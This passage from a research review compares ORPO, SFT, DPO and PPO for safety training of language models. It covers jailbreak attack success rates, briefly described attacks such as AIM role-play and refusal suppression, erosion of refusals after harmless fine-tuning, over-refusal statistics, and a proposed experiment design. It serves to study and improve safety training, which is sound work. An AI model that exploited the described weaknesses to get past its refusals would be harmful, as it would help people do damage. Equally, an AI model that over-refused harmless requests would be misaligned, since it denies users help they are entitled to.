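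Refusing a third of the harmless prompts is still a serious fault. Suppose a service receives 10 disguised harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious. At the Gemma rates, the ORPO model would probably answer none of the harmful requests and refuse 32 of the harmless ones. The SFT model would answer about four harmful requests and refuse 36 harmless ones. The model trained with reasoning would also answer about four harmful requests but refuse only one harmless one. Which model is best depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do.

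Llama's base model gave harmful answers to only 55.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, though nobody had trained it to refuse and it seldom used a stock refusal. Many of its other answers were probably harmless by accident, because the model continued the prompt instead of doing what it asked. SFT makes a model better at following requests, including harmful ones, so the fall to 47.8% may understate how much caution the model learned.

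Qwen3-8B was probably not a base model. Nguyen and colleagues list it as one, but they also describe it as a reasoning model with a thinking mode that they could switch on and off. It refused 17.2% of the XSTest prompts before they trained it. The single-stage evidence therefore comes from Llama and Gemma.

A larger problem is that the SFT and ORPO models trained on different data, although the study describes the data as matched. The SFT models trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO also needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers built 11,179 pairs for the ORPO models from the original BeaverTails data. These apparently included no Alpaca prompts. So the ORPO models saw almost three times as many safety examples as the SFT models, and all of their training data was about safety, compared with a fifth for the SFT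 models.

The ORPO runs also used a λ of 0.1, which gives the rejected answers little weight, so these models probably learned mostly by imitating safe answers, as in SFT. SFT alone on the same 11,179 chosen answers might have come close to ORPO's results. The extra safety data is therefore a more likely reason for ORPO's lead than the penalty on rejected answers.

The SFT models over-refused more than the ORPO models. The training data would suggest the opposite, since ORPO's included no ordinary requests. The phrase search may explain part of the difference. The two kinds of model learned from different versions of the BeaverTails answers, and if the original answers decline in more varied words, the search would miss more of ORPO's refusals. Checking this would require reading the answers.

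### The same safety data in several languages

Two multilingual studies trained models with SFT, DPO and ORPO on the same safety prompts, with SFT using only the chosen answers. Both started from chat models that already refuse most harmful requests in English, and measured how well further training extends this to other languages. They therefore provide little evidence about single-stage training, but they separate the effect of the loss from that of the data better than the two studies above.

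*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only 700 preference pairs, made by translating 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested the trained models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in several languages. Averaged over six of the languages, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 31.9% before training, 22.3% after SFT, 14.7% after DPO and 11.5% after ORPO. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the corresponding rates were 11.0%, 10.1%, 10.6% and 8.8%. Of the ten methods compared, only the paper's own did better than ORPO on these averages.

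They explain a model's safety in a given language by the gap between the average log probabilities it gives a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 1.58 in English, where the attack success rate was 9%, and 0.04 in Bengali, where the rate was 55%. ORPO's penalty depends on almost the same gap, so ORPO directly trains a quantity that correlates with refusal. The correlation doesn't prove that widening the gap causes refusals, because a model's general command of a language could affect both.

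Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Their training prompts came from a safety dataset in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe answer to each. They tried the same five learning rates and two batch sizes for every training method. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail in percent. The first figure in each cell is their average over ten languages. The second leaves out Swahili and is calculated from their results.

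| Starting model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3 / 11.5 | 15.6 / 6.4 | 14.1 / 4.9 | 13.1 / 3.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7 / 13.5 | 17.1 / 8.3 | 19.5 / 11.1 | 19.1 / 10.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 22.0 / 20.9 | 26.0 / 18.4 | 18.7 / 18.1 | 17.2 / 16.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 21.2 / 15.8 | 8.5 / 3.8 | 8.4 / 3.5 | 11.1 / 3.7 |

The Swahili results distort the published averages because Qin and colleagues count invalid (unnatural or irrelevant) answers as successful attacks. The Qwen models write Swahili so badly that their attack success rates in that language were about 95% or higher with SFT, DPO or ORPO. With one version of the paper's proposed method, Qwen-3's Swahili rate was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points came from invalid answers and only 6.7 from unsafe ones.

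On LLaMA-3 the Swahili result looks more like a real failure, because Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible except in the Qwen models' Swahili. ORPO's attack success rate in Swahili was 77.5%, compared with 53.3% for DPO and 69.5% before training. SimPO, which also has no reference model, reached 77.1%. These results are only weak evidence that a reference model protects behavior in languages missing from the training data, because the pattern did not hold on a second test, made from PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. There, DPO's Swahili rate was 68.2%, not far below ORPO's 72.8%, while the rate for SFT, which has no reference model either, was only 33.6%.

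Apart from Swahili, ORPO and DPO performed similarly. ORPO's average over the other nine languages was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than DPO's on three of the models and 0.3 points higher on the fourth. Differences this small can depend on the judge. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated the ORPO and DPO versions of Qwen-3 almost equally, at 18.9% each, while two newer judges, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, put DPO ahead by 0.6 and 1.0 points.

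Neither study reports an over-refusal rate for ORPO, though scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 15 languages suggest one was needed. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% before the safety training, 41.5% after DPO, 34.9% after ORPO and 17.7% after SFT. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the SFT model must often have failed to pick any option. It may have been refusing or have lost the ability to follow the format. Its low attack success rate could therefore come partly from a general failure to answer, and ORPO's score suggests a milder form of the same problem.

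### Why the results disagree

In both main studies, ORPO had a lower attack success rate than SFT, but it also had more safety data. Where SFT had the same data, the results are mixed. ORPO beat SFT on both models tested by Zhao, Hu and colleagues. In the nine-language averages from Qin and colleagues, ORPO beat SFT on two models, roughly tied on a third and lost on Qwen-3. Penalizing unsafe answers probably helps, but by less than the main studies suggest.

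The comparison with DPO is harder to reconcile. ORPO was 43 points worse than DPO on DataAdvisor, but the two stayed within about three points of each other in the multilingual averages on MultiJail. The kind of data can't fully explain this difference, because each study trained ORPO and DPO on the same pairs.

The starting model probably explains part of it. A chat model already tends to refuse, and both losses can strengthen that tendency. The SFT model that Janiak and colleagues used had no safety training, so each method had to teach refusal from the pairs. Single-stage training also starts from a model without safety training, which would make their result more relevant to ORPO as its inventors intended it.

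However, ORPO did generalize from base models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, at least to the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. With a λ of 0.1, those runs relied on imitation even more heavily than the LLaMA 7B runs, so the SFT term doesn't always keep a model from refusing unfamiliar requests. The base models were also newer than LLaMA 7B, which dates from early 2023. Text collected later probably contains many more chatbot refusals, which would make refusing easier to bring out.

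Tuning is the other likely explanation. Janiak and colleagues trained every method for five passes. ORPO's learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶, eight times DPO's, and what they call ORPO's β, probably λ, was 0.5. The only setting they report tuning is PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far. Judging by the searches Gorbatovski and colleagues ran, ORPO's learning rate was normal for training from a base model but very high after SFT. Five passes at such a high rate could make a model memorize the safe answers in its training data, and so do well on familiar prompts but badly on new ones, as ORPO did. Qin and colleagues gave every method the same hyperparameter search and did not find the large gap between ORPO and DPO.

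The training recipe may also have been poor. The LLaMA 7B runs used the full ORPO loss after an SFT stage. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, this gave a much lower win rate than using the odds-ratio penalty alone after SFT. There appears to be no published safety test of the penalty alone.

Changes to ORPO's set-up can matter as much as the choice between ORPO and DPO did in the multilingual studies, or more. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports several ORPO runs on a medical model. Replacing the HH-RLHF pairs with pairs from Safe-RLHF, a dataset with separate safety labels, raised the model's safety score from 81.5 to 86.1. Training all of the model's weights on the HH-RLHF pairs, instead of a small set of added weights, raised the safety score from 81.5 to 89.6 and lowered the medical score by about one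 point.

Only one study compares ORPO with DPO and PPO starting from a model without safety training. DPO and PPO had the best safety results, but the study gave ORPO a separate SFT stage. The single-stage ORPO runs were compared only with SFT, so they can't show whether skipping the SFT stage produces a less safe model than SFT followed by DPO.

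## Whether refusals survive training on other data

Most preference datasets are about helpfulness. UltraFeedback, which Hong and colleagues used for the Mistral models they released, covers instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) says it falls short on safety. Training on such data can weaken a model's existing refusal of the coffee request, even if no training pair mentions poison.

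### How harmless examples weaken a refusal

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. If it begins with "I can't help with that", it will usually go on refusing, but if it begins with "Sure", it will usually comply with a harmful request. Nearly all harmless training answers begin by helping. Training on them makes helpful openings more probable after ordinary prompts, and can also make them more probable after harmful prompts, through the same spill-over that makes rejected answers more probable under SFT. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this dependence on early words among several proposed explanations for why harmless training can weaken refusals. Others are that refusals rely on a small share of the model's weights, and that a model easily reverts to what it learned from its far larger pretraining data.

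*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all of a chat model's weights on just 100 harmless examples can badly disrupt its refusals. Examples can do this even if they don't directly conflict with the safety training. In one case, avoiding the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety still left the attack success rate at 54.2%, down from 83.0%.

How well refusals survive also depends on the starting model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), all the models resisted attacks well before further training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After that training, models that had learned safety only from instruction tuning lost much more of their resistance than models whose pretraining had included safety material, which became only marginally easier to attack.

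### Six training objectives on task data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the training objective affects this erosion. They trained five chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on GSM8K, engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity advice. Each run used between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens, equivalent to about 125 to 4,000 GSM8K problems at roughly 200 tokens per problem and solution.

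Three of the objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. KL-regularized fine-tuning adds a penalty to SFT for moving away from a reference model. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe text before each prompt, in both training and use. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave, such as a request for a logical fallacy, to some training prompts (half in this study). This is meant to make the model connect any bad behavior in the training answers with that instruction rather than adopt it as a general habit.

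Vennemeyer and colleagues then sent the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT in five disguises, such as a role-play or a request for a Wikipedia article. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rate depended mostly on the model family and hardly at all on the training objective. They report that the objectives diverged with more training tokens, and that models trained with SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest.

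After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. Compared with inoculation prompting, ORPO lowered the attack success rate by 0.6 points and math accuracy by 13.5 points, a poor tradeoff for someone training a model to do math.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for the same Llama model, averaged over the attacks and training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals.

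| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
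| KL-regularized | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

ORPO was lowest only on GSM8K, where it was about 2.1 standard errors below SFT if the two averages are independent. With four datasets and six objectives, one gap of that size could easily be due to chance. On the other three datasets, the intervals of all six objectives overlap.

Some of these averages don't fit the paper's conclusions. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that inoculation prompting keeps the attack success rate at or below SFT's and that KL regularization limits vulnerability, but both did worse than SFT on GSM8K. The claim that the objectives diverge with more training is also doubtful for ORPO and inoculation prompting. Their averages on GSM8K are 3.3 points apart, but they were 0.6 points apart at the largest budget. Unless the two sets of figures cover different attacks, more training brought these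 two objectives closer.

### What the ORPO runs tested

Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO. This gave both methods information about safety that SFT did not receive, although the study describes its data as matched. The results therefore can't show what ORPO does to refusals when none of the pairs concern safety. Unsafe rejected answers don't protect a model under every loss, since DPO also had them and did no better than SFT on GSM8K.

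Which loss the paper used is also unclear. Its printed ORPO formula leaves out the odds and applies the penalty to the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, summed over tokens instead of averaged. The appendix gives the penalty a weight of 0.05, half of what Hong and colleagues used for Mistral. In the example of the panicking speaker, the correct ORPO loss with that weight would push down on the blunt answer with a strength of 0.033, while the SFT term would pull toward the warm answer with a strength of 1. The printed formula gives a push of at most 0.05 on a similar scale. With either formula, the model would learn almost entirely by imitation, and it is hard to see why its refusals would hold up much better than under SFT.

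Training software commonly averages the SFT loss over tokens. If Vennemeyer and colleagues did that but summed the log probabilities inside the penalty, a badly ranked answer of 100 tokens could get a push of up to 5, which would make their method much more aggressive than ORPO.

The formulas may be careless summaries of standard software, since two others also contain errors. The DPO formula omits the reference model, and the KL regularization formula has a sign that would reward the model for moving away from its reference. If the DPO runs followed the printed formula, they used nearly the same loss as the SimPO variant that produced long, repetitive text. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle this, or say how many training runs each figure is based on.

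A simpler explanation for ORPO's result on GSM8K may be that it learned less of the task than the other methods, as its lower accuracy at small and medium budgets shows. A model that has changed less should have lost less of its earlier safety training. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all six objectives, which may have suited some better than others. The tokens of the rejected answers may also have counted toward the budget, in which case ORPO and DPO saw fewer math problems than SFT. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest instead that ORPO's optimization problem is harder, which slows learning at first and stabilizes the model later.

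They report no over-refusal rate either. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a better check on refusals after GSM8K training, with 420 harmful prompts, 350 harmless prompts and five training runs. The check uses a language model rather than a phrase search to recognize refusals, because fine-tuning can change how a model words them.

All of this concerns ORPO as a way to adapt a chat model that already refuses, not single-stage training from a base model.

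### Drift in personality-test answers

Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models questions from an Anthropic collection about the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The score is the probability that a model gives the answer typical of the trait. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, scores had risen most with SFT, but also with DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL regularization produced no statistically significant change at any token budget. Scores on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable for most training objectives.

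This result is surprising because ORPO's loss should be nearly the same as SFT's when the odds-ratio term has a weight of 0.05. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training and found that SFT was the main influence on the values they expressed. ORPO includes the SFT term, so it should cause similar drift. The unsafe rejected answers may have prevented it, or the ORPO models may have changed less overall.

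Personality questions are also an unreliable measure. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used the same Anthropic collection to compare small models with different pretraining and found that the models did not differ in a consistent direction. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the models' ranking depended on whether they were scored on probabilities or on written answers.

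A model can also score well on single traits without having a coherent personality. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) used SFT, DPO and ORPO to train models on essays by people with known personality profiles. They then asked each model to adopt all 32 possible profiles of five traits, with each trait either present or absent, and tested it with a questionnaire. The ORPO models matched at most 2 profiles, while guessing would match one on average. A stable Dark Triad score is therefore weak evidence that ORPO preserves a model's character, if the model has one.

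### DPO on helpfulness pairs

Lu and colleagues mainly studied refusals, and their experiment is closer to ordinary preference training. They took an early version of OLMo 2 1B and trained copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave every copy the same SFT, which included example refusals, and the same DPO training on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

After SFT, the model copy trained on extra web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts, and DPO then lowered that rate by 32.2 points. The copy trained on text about harmful scenarios and criticism of unsafe answers had no higher a refusal rate after SFT, but DPO lowered it by only 24.0 points. This copy also refused more harmless prompts than the web copy, so its refusals were more persistent but no more accurate.

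The web copy's refusal rate fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and by 51.9 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest. A test made up only of plainly harmful requests could therefore miss most of the drop in refusals.

When Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with human votes from Chatbot Arena, the web copy lost 9.1 points and the safety copy 6.8. This run used only about 20,000 pairs and a third as many training steps as the UltraFeedback run, so it doesn't show that human votes do less harm than GPT-4's ratings. Reinforcement learning on a task that involves no preferences, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, lowered the web copy's score by 16.9 points. Evidently, refusals can erode even when the training doesn't favor compliant answers over cautious ones.

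Losses this large may be typical only of lightly trained models. Before the experiment, the copies had been trained on about 49 billion tokens, very few by current standards. When Lu and colleagues started from a version trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and 84.7% of the harmful XSTest prompts after DPO.

ORPO could preserve refusals better or worse than DPO. Its SFT term trains the model directly on the openings of tens of thousands of helpful answers, which might weaken refusals further. But its penalty is usually small, so it would lower the probability of cautious answers less than DPO does. No published study appears to measure refusals before and after ORPO training on helpfulness pairs alone.

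### Safety training first, or both together

Newly trained refusals can also weaken. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to train three chat models to refuse. They then fine-tuned both these models and the originals on harmless instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. In the AIM attack, the user asks the model to play an amoral character, and in the refusal suppression attack, the user forbids common refusal phrases.

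| Test | Original models, before | Original models, after | Safety DPO, before | Safety DPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AIM | 41.1 | 73.5 | 2.7 | 43.6 |
| Attack success, refusal suppression | 28.8 | 39.4 | 1.7 | 14.9 |
| Over-refusal | 20.5 | 16.9 | 27.7 | 17.5 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of the safety training, but the safety-trained models remained clearly safer than the others. Over-refusal also fell, so the fine-tuning seems to have made the models more compliant with both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as asking where to buy a can of Coke.

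*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that safety training held up better in models that use tools. Safety in these tests mostly meant acting carefully on legitimate requests, for example asking for the right dose before changing a patient's prescription. Plaut trained four models with DPO for safety and then for helpfulness. After both stages, 84% of the safety gap between a model trained only for safety and one trained only for helpfulness remained. The same calculation on the figures from Guan and colleagues gives 42% for the AIM attack and 65% for refusal suppression. Plaut doesn't consider the two kinds of result contradictory, because checking before acting is a different skill from refusing and may overlap more with being helpful. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

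These experiments suggest an advantage of training in a single stage, because a developer who puts safety and helpfulness pairs into one ORPO run has no later helpfulness stage that could weaken the refusals. Lu and colleagues found that order matters, at least in pretraining. When they gave a model the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, its refusal rate later fell by about 21 points if the safety text came last and about 36 points if it came first.

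But training on safety and helpfulness together may not balance them better. Plaut also ran DPO on pairs chosen for both, and the resulting models fell on the same trade-off line as all the others, gaining about as much in one quality as they lost in the other. That run had far fewer usable pairs, which may have hurt its results.

Single-stage training also can't prevent refusals from eroding when somebody else fine-tunes the finished model. Vennemeyer and colleagues used ORPO for the later training, and Guan and colleagues used DPO to teach the refusals. Nobody appears to have tested whether refusals that a base model learned through ORPO survive later training as well as those learned through DPO.

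## An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to compare ORPO trained from a base model with DPO and PPO on preference, coherence and safety together. Gorbatovski and colleagues left out PPO and safety, Janiak and colleagues left out single-stage training, and Nguyen and colleagues left out DPO and PPO. The experiment proposed here is meant to fill that gap, and nobody has run it.

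### Five ways to train the same model

Each base model would go through five kinds of training:

- SFT alone
- ORPO in a single stage
- SFT, then ORPO's odds-ratio penalty without the SFT term
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then PPO with a reward model

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| ORPO and SFT alone | adding a penalty on rejected answers |
| ORPO and SFT then penalty | merging the two stages |
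| SFT then penalty and SFT then DPO | dropping the reference model |
| SFT then DPO and SFT then PPO | dropping the reward model |
| ORPO and SFT then PPO | all three simplifications together |

Comparing the penalty with DPO doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reference model, because DPO also sums log probabilities over tokens and doesn't use odds. A sixth kind of training could isolate that effect by subtracting the reference model's log odds ratio inside ORPO's penalty and leaving the rest of the loss unchanged. In the example of the panicking speaker, the subtraction would cancel the initial log odds ratio of 0.338, so the penalty would start at 0.693 instead of 0.538.

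DPO and PPO also differ in whether they use on-policy data. The experiment should keep this difference, because scoring such data is much of what a reward model is for.

### Data and base models

All five would use the same 60,000 preference pairs. SFT would train only on the chosen answers, and the reward model would train on the full pairs. This would avoid the unequal safety data in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

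The whole experiment would run twice, once with only helpfulness pairs and once with 12,000 of those pairs replaced by safety pairs. About 9,000 of the safety pairs would use harmful requests, with a safe answer as the chosen one and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. The other 3,000 would use harmless requests that look suspicious, with a helpful answer as the chosen one and a refusal as the rejected one. Without these, little in the training data would discourage a model from refusing every request that sounds dangerous.

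The experiment should use base models from two families, with one model of about 8 billion parameters and one of about 30 billion from each. They should be the newest models for which the developer has released a true base version. A quick refusal test before training would catch cases like Qwen3-8B, which was probably not a base model. At least one family should have public pretraining data, as OLMo does, so that researchers can search it for the test prompts.

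### Equal computation and equal tuning

Each pass takes three units of computation per pair for SFT, six for ORPO or its penalty, and eight for DPO. A limit of twelve units per pair would allow two passes of ORPO, four of SFT, two of SFT and one of the penalty, or one each of SFT and DPO. PPO can't fit within this limit because SFT and a reward model of the same size use nine units before PPO generates any answers. PPO should therefore get the computation it needs, and the results should include the amount used.

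Failing to tune the baseline is probably the most common error in this literature. Each kind of training should get 24 tuning trials, as many as Gorbatovski and colleagues gave single-stage ORPO. If the best setting is at the edge of the search range, the range should be extended. For single-stage ORPO, the range should include λ values of 3 and 10 and several values of β, because nobody has reported a search that covers them.

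The trials also need a rule for choosing the best setting. One option is to choose the setting with the highest win rate minus attack success rate minus over-refusal rate, measured on prompts that the final tests don't use. Choosing by win rate alone could select a setting that happens to be unsafe, which would make the method itself look unsafe in the final test.

### Which tests are still useful

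Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are near the highest seen. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

Saturation at the top matters less for models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, which usually score well below the leaders. The measure is also strict, because it uses the square root of the number of test items as the sample size. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 817 questions, which gives a sample size of about 29. With that sample size, the 6.7-point gap between its first and fifth models is less than one standard error. With all 817 questions, the gap would be about four standard errors.

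Akhtar and colleagues didn't cover WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT, XSTest or AlpacaEval, all of which researchers still use. *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) tests refusals on the first three and on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. *DACE* (November 2026), a paper on safety training, reports results on WildJailbreak and AlpacaEval 2.

For models of this size, the greater risk is a floor effect, where every method scores close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues' three ORPO models already scored close to zero on StrongREJECT, which leaves little room for another method to do better. On WildJailbreak, however, two of the three scored well above zero. AdvBench is also too easy, since one of the OLMo models that Lu and colleagues tested refused almost all of its prompts.

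Combining the easier tests adds fewer prompts than their total size suggests, because some prompts are near-duplicates. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and 30 new prompts. Removing 183 near-duplicates and five other prompts left 875. AdvBench, which a language model wrote, shrank from 520 prompts to 360.

Any public prompt may have been in the base model's pretraining data, but this matters less for comparing training methods than for ranking models, because all five versions start from the same base model. Overlap between the tests and the preference pairs is more serious, since a method that imitates the chosen answers could gain more from it than the others. The same duplicate search should therefore compare the training pairs with every test, especially TruthfulQA, because the original UltraFeedback data included prompts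 from it. If the safety pairs come from BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF, neither dataset is suitable as an unfamiliar test, because the two are closely related.

| Purpose | Recommended test | Prompts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | WildJailbreak | 2,000 | large, and not yet at the floor |
| Plain harmful requests | HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT without duplicates | about 850 | a basic check, probably near the floor |
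| Over-refusal | XSTest and new prompts of the same kinds | 250 + 750 | XSTest alone is too small |
| Preference and coherence | new two-turn conversations | 1,300 | no public test measures both well |
| Exact instructions | IFEval | all | a program can check the answers |
| Comparison with earlier studies | AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | most ORPO studies report it |

New over-refusal prompts are fairly easy to make. *Safety for Whom?* describes a generated set called FakeHarm, which includes 3,302 prompts that use words with two meanings and 2,537 that use figures of speech. A person should still read the 750 that go into the test, because if one is actually harmful, the test would count a correct refusal as an error.

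The new conversations should come from real users and have taken place after the base models' training data was collected. No standard benchmark for coherence could replace them. MT-Bench is too small, and Arena-Hard's prompts cover the wrong subjects.

### How to score an answer to a harmful request

A single label can't separate refusals from nonsense. *Safety for Whom?* applies two classifiers to the same answers, Llama Guard to detect unsafe content and WildGuard to detect refusals. Adding a check for broken text gives four outcomes: harmful, refused, unintelligible, or both safe and helpful. The experiment's results should include all four.

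*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) scores StrongREJECT answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. A vague or garbled reply to the request about drugging a colleague's coffee would therefore score low even without a refusal. This score is useful as a second measure because two models may comply equally often but differ in how much help they give.

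Errors by the judge make real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A true attack success rate of 20% would appear as 19.6%, and 17% would appear as 17.0%, so the 3-point difference would shrink to 2.6 points. Detecting it would take about 29% more prompts. People should label a sample of answers from each training method, because the correction changes if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers. Janiak and colleagues used 1,920 human-labeled answers to check their judge on five qualities.

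### How many prompts

Suppose ORPO's competitor has an attack success rate of 20% and ORPO's is 17%. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each model answers different prompts, the variance is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.301. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,630 prompts for each model.

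Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some prompts are harder than others for both models to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompts tend to be difficult for different models, though less so for one model with added defenses. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.151.

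Sampling several answers to each prompt would also reduce the variance. The same paper cites a finding that random sampling changes whether a model's answer is safe on about a quarter of prompts. If safe and unsafe answers are about equally likely on those prompts, sampling adds about 0.05 to each model's variance, which across the two models is 0.10 of the 0.151. Four answers per prompt would cut that 0.10 to 0.025.

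| Design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, one answer each | 2,630 per model |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 1,320 |
| Same prompts, four answers each | 660 |

These savings depend on the assumed correlation and sampling noise, so a small pilot should measure both. The 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts would be enough even if pairing helped less than expected.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise, because the model then always picks its most probable next token. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between prompts. It could also hide harmful answers, since a model that gives one to the coffee request 30% of the time might never do so at temperature zero.

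XSTest's 250 prompts are too few to measure over-refusal precisely. At an over-refusal rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.7 points. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 900 prompts, so the proposed set of 1,000 is large enough.

Related prompts provide less information than independent ones. If the 420 StrongREJECT prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used were 60 requests in seven forms, with a correlation of 0.3 between forms of the same request, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that handles both paired and grouped prompts.

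### How many training runs

Testing one model on more prompts can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that sets random choices such as the order of the training data.

The effect of the seed varies widely between methods. In *DACE*, three runs of each of two methods had standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.55 points on WildJailbreak. Harmfulness scores varied more in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs of the same fine-tuning. A single run can also reverse a ranking. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the method RepNoise had a lower harmfulness score than BECON with the first seed (15.7 versus 27.5), but a higher one when averaged over three seeds (32.3 versus 25.6).

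The table shows the smallest difference in attack success that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. It assumes 2,000 shared prompts with four answers each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds.

| Seeds per method | One base model | Average of four base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

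Five seeds per combination are a reasonable compromise, giving 200 final runs across five kinds of training, two datasets and four base models. In a two-stage method, each seed should include a new SFT run, because SFT results also vary between runs.

The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points may be too low. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy across three runs. If attack success varied that much, five seeds on one base model would detect only differences of 8 points or more. The 4.4 estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7 points.

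The proposed experiment could pool the variation from 20 groups of five runs on each dataset, which would narrow that interval to about 3.8 to 5.2. But pooling is valid only if the methods vary by similar amounts, and the amounts differed for RepNoise and BECON. If single-stage ORPO were much less predictable than the other methods, that would be a practical drawback even if its average was good.

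### Human raters and automatic judges

People would compare ORPO's answers with those from each of the other methods, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The two answers would appear in random order, and a tie would count as half a win. Each base model and seed would get an equal share of the comparisons.

Raters would also mark each answer for contradictions, broken text and drifting off topic, separately from their preference. They should read both turns of the conversation to catch contradictions between them. Automatic tests for repetition and contradiction can cover the answers that raters don't have time to read.

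An LLM judge could compare many more answers, but it shouldn't be the reward model used for PPO or come from the model family that rated the preference pairs, because these supplied the training signal. A judge from another developer is better, although it may still have learned similar preferences.

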